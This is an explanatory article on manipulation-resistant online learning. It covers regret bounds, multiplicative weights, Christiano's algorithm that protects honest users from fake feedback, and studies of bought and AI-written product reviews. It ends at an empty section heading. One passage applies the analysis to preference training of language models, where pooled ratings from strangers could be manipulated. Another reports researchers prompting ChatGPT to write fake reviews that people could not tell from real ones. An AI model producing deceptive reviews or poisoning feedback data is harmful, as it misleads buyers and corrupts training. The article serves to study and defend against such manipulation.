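# Manipulation-resistant online learning: learning from feedback when some users are strategic or adversarial

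## Online learning, regret and users who may lie

Manipulation-resistant online learning is the study of systems that learn from many users' feedback when some of those users may lie. Marketplaces, search engines and film recommenders all rely on reviews, ratings and clicks, and the companies that run them cannot vet everyone who provides this feedback. *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017), a Berkeley doctoral dissertation in computer science, describes a marketplace that learns to recommend merchants with good reviews. If a dishonest merchant pays people to write good reviews, the marketplace eventually recommends that merchant, and buyers are worse off even though the algorithm has worked as designed.

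Companies mostly respond to manipulation by looking for suspicious signs, such as odd wording in a review or a newly opened account. Christiano objects that manipulators can learn to look authentic, which leaves designers in an arms race they have no particular reason to expect to win. The alternative is an algorithm with a mathematical guarantee for honest users that holds even when the attackers know the algorithm perfectly and work together. Stating such a guarantee requires concepts from learning theory, most of which predate concerns about dishonest users.

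### Rounds, experts and regret

"Online" here means that data arrive one item at a time and the learner has to act on each item before seeing the next, with no separate training phase. It doesn't refer to the internet. The basic version of the problem is prediction with expert advice, where an expert is any fixed rule that recommends a choice in every round, even if its recommendations are bad. For example, an expert could be "recommend the cheapest seller" or "recommend the seller with the longest record".

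In each round, M experts each recommend a choice, and the learner picks one expert to follow, possibly at random. The learner then sees every expert's loss, a number measuring how bad the outcome was, and suffers the loss of the expert it followed. Losses in the examples below run from 0 to 1. Some of the papers let them run from −1 to 1, which changes only constants.

The theory makes no assumption about where the losses come from. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, a textbook on the subject, lets an adversary choose them with the express aim of making the learner fail. Under those rules a low total loss is too much to ask for, since every expert might be terrible. The usual yardstick is regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. If xₜ is the expert the learner follows in round t, and ℓₜ(x) is the loss of expert x in that round, then over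 T rounds

regret = Σ ℓₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σ ℓₜ(x).

A good learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its regret per round shrinks towards zero. Regret is relative to the experts on the list, so a learner can have zero regret and still serve people badly if none of those experts was any good.

The learner needs to randomise. Suppose there are two experts and the learner follows a predictable rule. In each round, an adversary can give a loss of 1 to the expert the learner is about to pick and 0 to the other. After T rounds the learner has lost T. The two experts' losses also add up to T, so the better one has lost at most T/2, and the regret is at least T/2 whatever the rule. Randomising prevents this attack, provided the adversary has to fix the losses before seeing which expert the learner has drawn.

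### Multiplicative weights

The standard algorithm for this problem is multiplicative weights. Researchers in machine learning, optimisation and game theory have each discovered it more than once, according to the survey *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012). Every expert starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the learner follows an expert with probability proportional to its weight. After seeing the losses, the learner multiplies each expert's weight by (1 − η × loss), where η is a learning rate of at most ½.

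Take two experts, A and B, with η = ½. B does badly in the first two rounds and A does badly in the third.

| Round | Weights before (A, B) | Chance of following (A, B) | Losses (A, B) | Learner's expected loss | Weights after (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 | 0.50 | 1, 0.5 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0, 1 | 0.33 | 1, 0.25 |
| 3 | 1, 0.25 | 4/5, 1/5 | 1, 0 | 0.80 | 0.5, 0.25 |

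The learner's expected total loss is about 1.63. The best single expert, A, has a total loss of 1, so the regret is about 0.63. The learner's largest loss came in round 3, when it had an 80% chance of following A and A failed. That failure only halves A's weight, and B's two earlier failures still count, so the learner has a two-thirds chance of following A in round 4.

Arora and colleagues prove that the learner's expected total loss is at most any expert's total loss, plus η times the sum of the absolute values of that expert's losses, plus (ln M)/η. For A in the example, this comes to 1 + 0.5 + 1.39 = 2.89. The bound is nearly useless here, since nobody can lose more than 3 in three rounds, but it becomes useful over longer runs. A large η makes the learner drop bad experts quickly but also makes it overreact. Setting η near √(ln M / T) balances these effects and gives regret of order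 √(T log M).

Orabona also gives the constant for a close variant of the algorithm, whose regret is at most √(2T ln M) when losses are no larger than 1. With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 303, or 0.03 per round. With 10,000 experts over the same number of rounds, it is about 429. Much of the later theory relies on the bound growing this slowly as experts are added.

All of this assumes that the learner sees the loss of every expert, but often it sees only the loss of the one it chose. This is called bandit feedback, after the gambler who learns about a slot machine only by playing it. For example, a buyer can report how a purchase from one seller went, but not how it would have gone with the others. A spam filter has a similar problem, because users can complain only about the mail that reaches them. Bandit feedback makes learning slower and lies harder to catch.

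### Adding users

So far there has been one learner, who trusts every observation. Real services pool the experience of many people because pooling lowers each person's regret. If N users each make k decisions on their own, each has regret of about √(k log M). If they pool their data and act as one learner over T = kN rounds, their total regret is about √(kN log M), and each user's share is √(k log M / N). With M = 1,000 experts and k = 10 decisions each, a user alone has a regret bound of about 8, when the most anyone can lose is 10. If 1,000 users pool their data, the bound for each falls to about 0.26 (both figures leave out constants). This reduction depends on every report being true and on the users wanting the same thing.

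*Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) models users explicitly. Each round now serves one user, uₜ, whose identity the learner knows before choosing. The experts make recommendations, the learner follows one, and the user experiences the loss and reports it. In the 2016 version, users post their reports on a public bulletin board. Honest users post the true losses, but others can post anything. Identities matter a great deal because a user's past record is the learner's main evidence about whether to believe that user's next report.

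Now let H, the honest set, be a group of users who report their losses truthfully. The learner does not know who is in it. Three quantities follow, with every sum running only over rounds in which uₜ belongs to H:

- the honest-user loss, L(H) = Σ ℓₜ(xₜ)
- the benchmark, OPT(H) = minₓ Σ ℓₜ(x)
- honest-user regret, L(H) − OPT(H)

OPT(H) is what the members of H would have lost if they had recognised each other at the start and all followed the expert that turned out best for them as a group. An algorithm is manipulation-resistant if its honest-user regret has a bound that holds whatever the other users report. The first such algorithm learns which users each expert should advise.

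Minimising the total reported loss can harm real buyers, because liars can report whatever loss they choose. Suppose 600 rounds serve real buyers and 400 serve accounts paid by a bad seller. If the service always recommends a decent seller, the buyers lose 0.1 per round, or 60 in all, and the paid accounts report the maximum loss of 1 each time, for a reported total of 460. If it always recommends the bad seller, the buyers lose 0.6 per round, or 360 in all, and the paid accounts report 0, so the reported total is 360. Minimising reported loss therefore favours the bad seller, even though real buyers lose six times as much.

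Christiano proves the bounds for every subset of users at once, without a statistical model of honest users. The bounds apply to reported losses, so they hold even for a subset of liars, although they are meaningless there. Honesty matters only at the last step, when we infer low real losses from low reported ones.

So H can be any group whose reports we have reason to care about, including one whose members merely share tastes. On a restaurant site, vegetarians might be one such group and steak lovers another. Each group would look like saboteurs to the other, since each pans what the other recommends, yet the guarantee covers both. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, makes the same point about groups with incompatible preferences, and also notes that a smaller group can have a better benchmark, because one expert can suit it more closely, but has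 fewer members to share the losses from finding out who belongs. Nobody has to choose a group size in advance, because the algorithm runs the same way for any H. H is used only to work out what the guarantee is worth.

### Who sends bad feedback

An adversarial user may report anything, knows everything about the system, and can collude with others. Nearly all the theorems assume this kind of opponent. *Coordinated Attacks against Contextual Bandits* (2022) also lets adversarial users return any reward based on the whole history of interactions, but it assumes that they make up less than half of all users. Christiano doesn't need this limit, and the guarantees still hold, in weaker form, when most users are hostile. The model is pessimistic, since most people who leave misleading reviews are not following a worst-case strategy, but a bound that covers the worst case covers them too.

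A strategic user misreports only when it benefits them. Someone who wants more obscure jazz in their recommendations might give one star to pop records they think are decent. Worst-case bounds limit the harm such a user does to others, but they don't ensure that honest users stay honest. Christiano concedes that the 2014 protocol is not incentive-compatible for honest users, meaning that telling the truth is not always their best policy. This seems a real gap, because anyone who starts to exaggerate drops out of H, and if exaggerating helps users, H could be rather small.

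Honest users also make mistakes, such as misremembering a purchase or clicking the wrong star. The 2014 paper groups "malicious or incompetent" users together, and its main example shows why this is reasonable. Alice can do Bob a favour at a cost of 1 to herself. The favour is worth slightly more than 1 to Bob on average, but in any given case it is worth either zero or some larger amount. If Bob reports that he got nothing, that one report is not enough to tell whether Alice did the favour and the luck was bad, Alice only claimed to have done it, or Bob is lying.

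A careless user can therefore count as outside H, and the bound then limits the harm he does to others but does not protect him. If his mistakes are small or roughly cancel out, he can instead count as inside H, because his reported losses still track his real ones well enough.

Sybils are many fake accounts run by one attacker. In the example from *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009), a vendor creates several identities and uses each to rate his own product up and his competitors' products down. In Christiano's dissertation, the bound on the extra loss to honest users depends on the number of dishonest users, not on how much false data they send. One account with ten thousand fake reviews is therefore manageable, but where accounts are free, a sensible attacker will instead create ten thousand accounts with one fake review each, which is a much bigger problem.

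### Where the problem came from

The formal problem grew out of work on the security of recommender systems in the 2000s. The 2009 paper with the scheming vendor is a typical example. It found that common nearest-neighbour methods, which recommend whatever similar users liked, can be highly susceptible to manipulation, and that two other classes of algorithm are relatively robust. Resnick and Sami's "influence limiter" (2007) and the DSybil system (2009) aimed to limit what fake accounts could achieve. This work is part of a wider literature on reputation systems, which collect and combine feedback about people's past behaviour. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) traces that literature through computer security, economics and social psychology.

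The closest earlier work is a 2005 paper by Awerbuch and Kleinberg on "competitive collaborative learning". They already aimed for honest users to do nearly as well as if all of them had picked the single best option. But they assumed that, at any given time, an option has the same expected loss for every honest user. This assumption fails when a seller treats some customers well and cheats others.

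Christiano's 2014 paper dropped it and gave a guarantee for every group of honest users at once, in a setting where pairs of users decide whether to deal with each other. The 2016 paper did the same for expert advice. The 2017 dissertation combined the two, added bandit feedback, and showed how a social network can help separate honest users from the rest.

The examples in these papers are merchants, films and web pages. Human feedback has since become widely used in preference training, which adjusts a language model towards answers that people rated higher. Usually, people see two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well on it. Some developers also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ordinary users of a chatbot. This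 is also learning from user feedback, with the rater in place of the user and the rating in place of the reported loss. The feedback is partial in the bandit sense, since people rate only the answers they see. There are differences, because ratings usually arrive in large batches instead of round by round, and there is no short list of experts to choose from. But Christiano's abstract opens with feedback "used to define learning systems' objectives", which fairly describes a rater's click. A developer who fits one reward model to everybody's ratings, regardless of who sent them, is pooling reports from strangers much as the marketplace does.

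## Why pooled feedback loses its guarantee under manipulation

Suppose a marketplace offers the same product from two sellers and recommends whichever has the lower average reported loss. Honest buyers lose g on average with the good seller and g + Δ with the bad one, so Δ is the gap in quality. A share p of all reports comes from paid accounts, which always give the good seller a loss of 1 and the bad seller a loss of 0. Every report covers both sellers. The pooled averages are then

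- good seller: (1 − p)g + p
- bad seller: (1 − p)(g + Δ)

The bad seller wins when (1 − p)Δ is less than p, or equivalently when p exceeds Δ/(1 + Δ). The good seller's quality, g, cancels out. This means the attacker needs slightly more than Δ fake reports for every honest one.

| Gap between sellers (Δ) | Share of fake reports needed | Fake reports per 1,000 honest ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37.5% | 600 |
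| 0.1 | 9.1% | 100 |
| 0.02 | 2.0% | 20 |

Overturning an obvious choice takes a big attack, and overturning a close call takes a small one. Close calls matter less to each buyer, but the harm adds up. If 2,000 of 10,000 reports are fake, the attacker can overturn any gap up to 0.25, and the 8,000 honest buyers then lose up to 2,000 between them. The same sum works for any p up to one half: each fake report can cost honest buyers a total of up to 1, as much as one purchase turning from perfect to worthless. (Averages are unusually easy to move. Medians behave differently, and come up later.)

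### What the regret theorem still guarantees

Multiplicative weights fails in the same way. With g = 0.2, Δ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, a fifth of them fake, the good seller's average reported loss is 0.36 and the bad seller's is 0.24. If the learning rate is set as before, the bad seller's weight ends up more than 20,000 times the good seller's.

The regret theorem still holds. The bad seller is the best expert by reported losses, with a total of 2,400, and the learner's reported loss exceeds that by no more than about 118, as the theorem guarantees. But the honest buyers lose about 750 more than they would have lost with the good seller. The theorem doesn't bound this extra loss because it covers only reported losses.

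It does imply a weak guarantee for honest users. Split the learner's regret against any expert into honest rounds and fake rounds. In a fake round the learner's reported loss can be at most 1 lower than the expert's, so fake rounds can hide at most pT of honest regret. Hence

honest-user regret ≤ √(2T ln M) + pT.

Averaged over the rounds, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second does not. With 1,000 experts and a million rounds, the first term is about 3,700, so 3,700 fake reports, or 0.37% of the total, would double the bound. In this sense, naive pooling is vulnerable even to a vanishing share of manipulators, as Christiano warns. The second term counts reports rather than people, so one account that reports often can do as much damage as a large group.

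### Learning alone

The simplest remedy is to stop pooling. If a buyer's recommendations depend only on that buyer's own reports, nobody else's lies can affect them. The drawback is that each buyer then incurs a solo learner's regret, about √(k log M).

With 1,000 experts, a lone buyer needs about 1,380 purchases, or 26 years of weekly shopping, before the bound falls to 0.1 per purchase. A thousand honest buyers who pool their reports need only one or two purchases each to reach the same bound.

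Pooling helps just as much in the easiest case, where one of the 1,000 experts is never wrong. A learner can follow the majority and drop every expert that errs. Each mistake then removes at least half of the remaining experts, so the learner makes at most nine. Buyers who learn alone may each make nine mistakes, while buyers who pool their feedback make at most nine in total.

Learning alone is so slow that a buyer can do better using a pool that contains fake reports. If 10% of the reports in a large pool are fake, the pooled bound stays below the solo bound until the buyer has made roughly 1,100 decisions. These are worst-case bounds, and real buyers may do better either way, but pooling's early advantage is probably part of why companies tolerate some manipulation.

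### Copying a target's ratings

Nearest-neighbour recommenders compromise by pooling feedback only from people whose past ratings best match the user's. Requiring past agreement gives less protection than it seems to, because agreement is easy to fake. An attacker can copy a target's known ratings, become one of the target's closest neighbours, and then give a high rating to the product they want to promote. An attacker who doesn't know any particular target's ratings can still match many users by rating most products the way ordinary users do.

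*Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, by Benjamin Van Roy and Xiang Yan, uses an example to show how much harm manipulation can do. Honest users all agree that odd-numbered products deserve a 1 and even-numbered products a 0. Products come in pairs, and each honest user rates some pairs and leaves the others blank. For every honest profile, the manipulators add a copy that keeps its ratings and fills its blanks with wrong ratings, so half of all profiles are fake.

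A new user now rates the products in order, and the system has to predict the rating of the next good one. Honest profiles that match the user's history and include this product give it a 1, and so do their fake copies. When a matching honest profile leaves the product blank, its fake copy gives it a 0. These three groups of ratings are the same size, so the prediction is 2/3 instead of 1. It stays at 2/3 even after hundreds of ratings, because a longer history eliminates honest and fake profiles at the same rate. The root-mean-square error over all products stays at 1/(3√2), or about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

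Van Roy and Yan prove that what they call linear methods do much better. A linear method learns a probability distribution over whole rating profiles. When it trains on mixed data, the result is the distribution it would have learned from the honest profiles, averaged with the one it would have learned from the fakes, in proportion to their numbers. If a share β of the profiles is fake and the user has rated k products, the average distortion of the predictions is at most

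(1/k) ln(1/(1 − β)).

Distortion means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The bound holds even if the manipulators coordinate and have seen all the honest data, because the mixture gives any sequence of ratings at least 1 − β times the probability that the honest distribution gives it. The loss in log-probability over the whole sequence therefore cannot exceed ln(1/(1 − β)), and this total is spread over k predictions. Multiplicative weights works much the same way. The honest distribution acts as an expert with a starting weight of 1 − β, and weight shifts back to it each time the fake distribution predicts badly.

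With 10% of profiles fake, a system that would otherwise be right 80% of the time can still be right 75% of the time if each new user rates 21 products before getting recommendations. With half the profiles fake, the same formula requires 139 ratings, which is a lot to ask of a new customer.

Van Roy and Yan also ran a test on Netflix data, adding 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake profiles to 4,000 real users' ratings of 500 films. The fake profiles gave top marks to half the films and realistic marks to the rest. The nearest-neighbour method's predictions shifted by far more than the linear bound. Predictions from a linear method shifted by less than the bound, as did those from a naive Bayes method that behaves like a linear one given enough data. Naive Bayes was also the most accurate of the three for users with long histories.

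The bound covers average distortion over the products a user rates, but a seller usually cares about one product. Van Roy and Yan say that predictions for a single product may still change a lot. The bound also assumes that the new user's tastes follow the distribution learned from honest profiles, so it doesn't help someone with unusual tastes.

### Catching fakes by how they look

Filtering out suspicious reports leads to the arms race mentioned earlier, which Christiano criticizes partly for its secrecy. He notes that Google executives have insisted on keeping ranking algorithms secret because manipulators might exploit them. He calls this "security by obscurity" and hopes that people will eventually see it as they now see pre-modern cryptography. Many old ciphers were safe only while outsiders did not know how they worked. Designers of modern ciphers publish the method, and users keep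 only a key secret. A filter for fake reviews usually has the same weakness as the old ciphers, because anyone who learns which signs trigger it can avoid them.

The signs of an authentic review are now easy to copy. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, measured the length, slang and spelling mistakes of real Amazon reviews, then instructed ChatGPT o1, an older OpenAI model, to write reviews that matched, with about five mistakes in every ten reviews. Three hundred British adults then judged a set of 50 reviews, half of them real. They were right 50.8% of the time, and language models did no better. People were too suspicious of praise and too ready to believe fake complaints, while the models tended to accept everything as real.

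Purpose-built detectors can do better, at least on familiar material. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) trained one on machine-written reviews of businesses. It scored 99.98% on F1, a measure that combines missed fakes and false alarms, when the test data resembled the training data, but its performance dropped on an outside benchmark of Reddit posts, news and film reviews. Some of that drop may be due to the change of subject, but in an arms race one would expect a filter to work only on the kinds of text it was trained on.

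A platform can also look beyond the text of reviews to their timing and the history of the accounts that posted them. Trustpilot, a site for reviews of businesses, removes about 6% of reviews as fake and finds roughly 82% of those automatically, according to company reports cited in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026). These figures count only the reviews that Trustpilot caught, so outsiders can't use them to tell how many fake reviews it missed.

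### Bought reviews on Amazon

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) directly observes sellers buying fake reviews, while most studies have to guess which reviews are fake. Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants joined Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers, and identified about 1,500 products on offer. The groups averaged about 16,000 members each. Usually, the reviewer buys the product, leaves a five-star review and gets a full refund. For about 15% of the products, sellers also offered an extra payment, typically around $6.

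One of these reviews needs few extra sales to pay for itself. By the researchers' calculations, a $25 product needs 2.4 extra sales to cover one fake review if it costs $15 to make, and 8.1 if it costs $20. Cheaply made goods therefore gain the most, which is the opposite of what a buyer would want.

After recruitment began, the products' average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, and estimated sales went from about 16 units a week to 20. Sellers also tended to cut prices and advertise more at the same time, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the reviews. To isolate it, He and colleagues used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020, which left the sellers of 74 products that had started buying reviews at about that time with little benefit. The sales rank of those products worsened by about 22%, while the rank of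 products whose sellers bought reviews at other times improved by about 16%. The pandemic was disrupting online shopping that same month, which could have skewed the comparison, but the analysis adjusts for week-by-week changes that affected all products. The researchers also found no such difference when they assumed the deletion had happened four weeks earlier or later.

In *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio report that average ratings fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars in the eight weeks after sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers. A product that real buyers rate at 4.1 can show 4.4 if a third of its reviews are bought five-star ones. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when their sellers started buying reviews, more than a fifth of ratings were one-star two months after the buying stopped. These ratings are evidence against the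 argument, made by some economists, that fake reviews might work like advertising and help good new products get noticed.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews, and its filters appear to have targeted the fakes accurately. But deletion took over 100 days on average, with a median of 53 days, while the median recruitment campaign lasted six days. Sellers had usually benefited from the reviews before Amazon removed them.

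The Amazon evidence also weakens the case for purchase verification, a popular fix. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems without trustworthy purchase verification are open to mechanised fraud, but 98% of the reviews Amazon deleted carried its "verified purchase" label, compared with 96% of those it kept. The reviewers really had bought the products. Verification does make each fake review more expensive, which probably explains why sellers in this market mostly praise their own products. To attack a rival, they would have to pay full price for the rival's product.

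### How common fakes are, and what AI has changed

Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate from the UK Department for Business and Trade that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms is likely to be fake. That is just above the 9.1% threshold in the two-seller example with a gap of 0.1. The comparison is loose because most of these fakes praise a product without attacking its rivals, and because many products will have no fake reviews while some will have far more than a tenth.

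Generating the text of fake reviews now costs almost nothing. At OpenAI's July 2024 price for GPT-4o mini, the output for a million reviews of about 33 words each, the average length on Trustpilot, would have cost under $30. Accounts that look real are still expensive, as are the purchases that some sites require.

Lerman and colleagues looked for traces of this change in 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. They compared the seven days before and the seven days after each of ten dates on which OpenAI cut prices or released models. Verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction or experience, were the control group. Relative to those, ratings in unverified reviews fell by 0.017 stars, and the share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points. Most of the effect came from new models, and little from price cuts.

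Lerman and colleagues read this as firms using AI to attack competitors, though they concede that Trustpilot may be better at removing fake praise. Another possible explanation is that angry customers used the new models to write up real complaints. The effect is small, but it covers only the immediate response to each release and excludes everything Trustpilot had already removed, so it can't be used to estimate what share of reviews is fake.

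Regulators are trying to make fake reviews more expensive. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can fine businesses up to 10% of global turnover, and review platforms must also comply (Taylor Wessing, *The CMA steps up its fight against fake reviews*, 2026). Going after sellers alone could be difficult, since 84% of the products that He and colleagues could match to US trademark records belonged to sellers in China.

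### One planted vote

The two-seller arithmetic treats honest reports as fixed, but people often see earlier ratings before giving their own. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested how this affects ratings in a five-month experiment on a news site similar to Reddit, published in 2013. In a sample of 101,281 comments, they randomly gave some an initial upvote and others an initial downvote. They randomised because a comment with many upvotes may simply be a good comment.

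MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that a planted upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised final ratings by 25%. Planted downvotes also attracted more downvotes, but other readers corrected them and the effects cancelled out. The upward effect appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT or general news. According to Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, there was little sign that the planted votes attracted a different sort of voter, and at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

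Readers don't always correct a downvote. A similar experiment on Reddit, *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), randomly gave an upvote to about 31,000 posts and a downvote to about as many others, then checked the scores four days later. In a comparison with less skewed scores, upvoted posts scored significantly higher than untouched ones, and downvoted posts scored significantly lower.

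Herding of this kind gives a fake report influence beyond its own vote, so the thresholds in the table are too generous to the defender. It also weakens guarantees about honest users. A planted vote can raise an honest user's rating, so that the loss they report differs slightly from what they would have reported unprompted, and an algorithm that bounds reported losses can't correct for the difference. A site could avoid much of this by hiding the score until a person has voted.

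## Letting each expert learn which users to advise

If an expert sat out every round that served a liar, its record would contain only true reports, so fake reports could not hurt it. Nobody knows who the liars are, so the learner must infer from the reports which rounds each expert should sit out. Christiano's 2016 algorithm does this while still letting honest users benefit from each other's data.

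### Experts that sit out rounds

Avrim Blum introduced "sleeping experts" in 1997, and Yoav Freund and colleagues developed the idea in the same year. A sleeping expert gives advice in some rounds, when it is "awake", and abstains in the others. This suits if-then rules, such as "if the meeting is with a student, suggest the afternoon", which apply only when their condition holds. Blum and Mansour's *From External to Internal Regret* lists calendar management, text sorting and search queries among the uses.

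The learner keeps a weight for every expert, awake or not. In each round it follows one of the awake experts, with probability proportional to weight. It then updates all the weights, using the actual loss for each awake expert and the learner's own expected loss for each sleeping expert. Suppose experts A, B and C hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the weight, and B is asleep. The learner follows A with probability 5/7 and C with probability 2/7. If A's loss is 0 and C's is 1, the learner's expected loss is 2/7, so it assigns B a loss of 2/7 as well. B's share of the weight then stays at exactly 30%, so B neither gains nor loses influence by being asleep.

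The usual regret bound still holds, except that it compares the learner with each expert only over the rounds in which that expert was awake. In those rounds, the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most O(√(T log M)), where O(·) hides a constant factor.

### One copy for every set of users

Using sleeping experts is a direct but slow way to protect honest users. The learner makes a copy of every expert for every possible set of users, and wakes each copy only in rounds that serve a member of its set. One of these is a copy of the best expert for the honest users, and it is awake exactly when an honest user arrives. The learner does nearly as well as this copy over those rounds, which means it has low honest-user regret.

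With M experts and N users, there are M × 2ᴺ copies. Regret depends only on the logarithm of that number, which is log M + N log 2, so the bound is O(√(T(log M + N))). Considering every possible set of honest users therefore adds only N under the square root. But the computation is infeasible, since 1,000 experts and 10,000 users would need more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ copies.

If each copy's starting weight is a product of one factor per user, multiplicative updates preserve that form, so the learner can store the factors instead of the copies. Christiano acknowledges this shortcut in his dissertation, but notes that it has to treat users independently, so it can't use the knowledge that an honest person's friends are probably honest too. His own method is also fast and can use such knowledge, which seems to be the best reason to prefer it.

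### A small learner for every expert and user

Christiano's idea is to reverse the problem. The algorithm keeps one copy of each expert, and learns which users that expert should advise.

The method uses two kinds of learner, both running multiplicative weights. A main learner keeps a weight A(x) for each expert x, and these weights start out equal. Each pair of an expert and a user also has a small learner with two options, "advise" and "stay silent", which start at 50% each. Each round of the basic version, Algorithm 1 in Christiano's 2016 paper, goes as follows.

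1. The service sees which user, uₜ, it is serving.
2. For each expert x, it looks up z(x), the probability that the small learner for x and uₜ currently gives to "advise".
3. It multiplies z(x) by A(x), rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and follows expert x with the resulting probability, p(x).
4. The user reports a loss ℓ(x) for every expert. The service's expected loss, ℓ(p), is the average of these losses weighted by p.
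5. The small learner for x and uₜ charges "advise" the expert's loss, ℓ(x), and charges "stay silent" the service's loss, ℓ(p).
6. The main learner charges expert x a blend of the two, z(x)ℓ(x) + (1 − z(x))ℓ(p).

In step 5, an expert advises a user more often if its advice does better than the service's on that user's reports, and less often if it does worse. Step 6 is the sleeping-experts rule for an expert that is only partly awake.

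Suppose one expert recommends the decent seller from earlier and another recommends the bad one. After running for a while, the service serves a paid account, which reports a loss of 1 for the decent seller and 0 for the bad one.

| | Expert for the decent seller | Expert for the bad seller |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the main learner | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability of advising this user | 0.10 | 0.90 |
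| Chance that the service follows it | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Loss the user reports | 1 | 0 |
| Loss the main learner charges | 0.38 | 0.03 |

The service's expected loss is 0.31. The decent seller's expert has a loss only 0.07 higher, because it hardly advises this account any more. The service mostly recommends the bad seller to the paid account, which harms nobody. For a real buyer, the decent seller's expert might advise with probability 0.9 and the bad seller's with probability 0.1, and the service would then recommend the decent seller 97% of the time.

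The main learner adjusts much more slowly than the small learners. Its learning rate is √(log M / T), while theirs is √(N/T), which equals 1/√k if every user makes k decisions. With 1,000 experts, 10,000 users and 20 decisions each, the rates are about 0.006 and 0.22. The main learner can change slowly because it receives 200,000 reports, while each small learner receives only 20. Suppose an account always reports a loss of 1 for a good expert while the service's reported loss on that account stays near 0.1. The expert's probability of advising the account then falls from 50% to about 24% after five reports and 9% after ten.

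This example needs ten million small learners, but each round updates only the thousand that involve the current user. Christiano lists the memory requirement as an open problem and would like storage to grow with N + M instead of N × M. The algorithm also needs a reported loss for every expert, which bandit feedback doesn't provide.

### Why the bound holds

The advantage of expert x over the service in round t is aₜ(x) = ℓₜ(pₜ) − ℓₜ(x). The honest-user regret against x is the sum of aₜ(x) over the rounds in which the service serves members of H. The proof bounds this sum in two steps, using the sum of zₜ(x)aₜ(x) over all rounds, which is the advantage x gains by advising.

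**An expert does almost as well as if it had advised only H.** In symbols,

Σ over H's rounds of aₜ(x) ≤ Σ over all rounds of zₜ(x)aₜ(x) + O(√(TN)).

Each small learner has low regret against both of its fixed options, so we can compare it with always advising if its user is in H and with always staying silent otherwise. If the learning rate is ε and the user appears in Tᵤ rounds, the learner's regret is at most of order εTᵤ + 1/ε. Summing over all N users gives εT + N/ε, and setting ε = √(N/T) makes both terms equal to √(TN).

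**No expert can beat the service for long while advising.** In symbols,

Σ over all rounds of zₜ(x)aₜ(x) ≤ O(√(T log M)).

The blended charges in step 6 average to exactly ℓ(p) under the main learner's weights. In the table, 0.8 × 0.377 + 0.2 × 0.031 = 0.308, which is the service's expected loss. The ordinary regret theorem for the main learner therefore bounds the service's total loss by the total charge to any expert x, plus O(√(T log M)). That charge includes part of the service's own loss, (1 − z(x))ℓ(p), and subtracting this part from both sides gives the inequality above.

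Combining the two inequalities gives

honest-user regret ≤ O(√(T(log M + N))).

The proof assumes nothing about the losses that users outside H report. It uses H only to choose what to compare each small learner with, so the bound holds for every H at once. The update rule printed in the paper has a sign error that would reward experts for high losses, but the regret bound it is meant to give is standard. The learning rates depend on T. A service that doesn't know T can start with a guess, then double it and restart each time the guessed number of rounds runs out.

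The proof also covers accounts that report truthfully until they gain influence and then lie. A small learner's regret bound holds for any sequence of reports, so an account that makes k reports can cause an expert a net loss of only about √k over its whole history. Its lies can do more harm than that only if its other reports have first helped the expert.

### Two refinements

The basic bound is poor when H is a small group on a large site, because T counts everyone's rounds. One cause is that an expert can lose weight by advising users outside H, even if its average loss on them equals the service's. Suppose its loss on these users is 1 lower than the service's half the time and 1 higher the other half. With a learning rate of 0.1, its weight goes up by 10% and down by 10% equally often. Each pair of changes multiplies the weight by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so after 100 pairs the expert has lost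 63% of its weight.

Christiano's remedy adds a penalty for advising, equal to the learning rate times the squared gap between the expert's loss and the service's. An expert then advises outsiders only if the benefit makes up for this loss of weight. With this change, the log M part of the bound depends on the number of rounds serving H, apart from a term of order √(T log log T). The ideal learning rate also depends on H, so the algorithm runs several versions of each expert with different rates. For 200,000 rounds, it needs 18 versions of each.

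The other refinement changes the probability at which the small learners start. Starting at 50% amounts to expecting half of the users to be honest, so if 90% are honest, it is better to start at 90%. The loss from learning about a user is the natural logarithm of one over the starting probability of the right answer. Starting at 50% makes this loss 0.69 for every user, while starting at 90% makes it 0.11 for each honest user and 2.30 for each dishonest one, or 0.33 on average. Nobody knows the right share in advance, so the full algorithm tries many starting points in parallel and performs nearly as well as the best of them.

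If a share β of users is dishonest, and they account for the same share of rounds, these refinements give

honest-user regret ≤ O(√((1 − β)T(log M + N·h(β)))),

again leaving out the slowly growing term. Here h(β) = β log(1/β) + (1 − β) log(1/(1 − β)) is the binary entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when everyone is honest or everyone is dishonest, and highest when β is one half. N·h(β) is roughly the logarithm of the number of ways to choose βN dishonest users out of N. The honest users pay for the number of sets that might have been the right one.

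### What honest users pay

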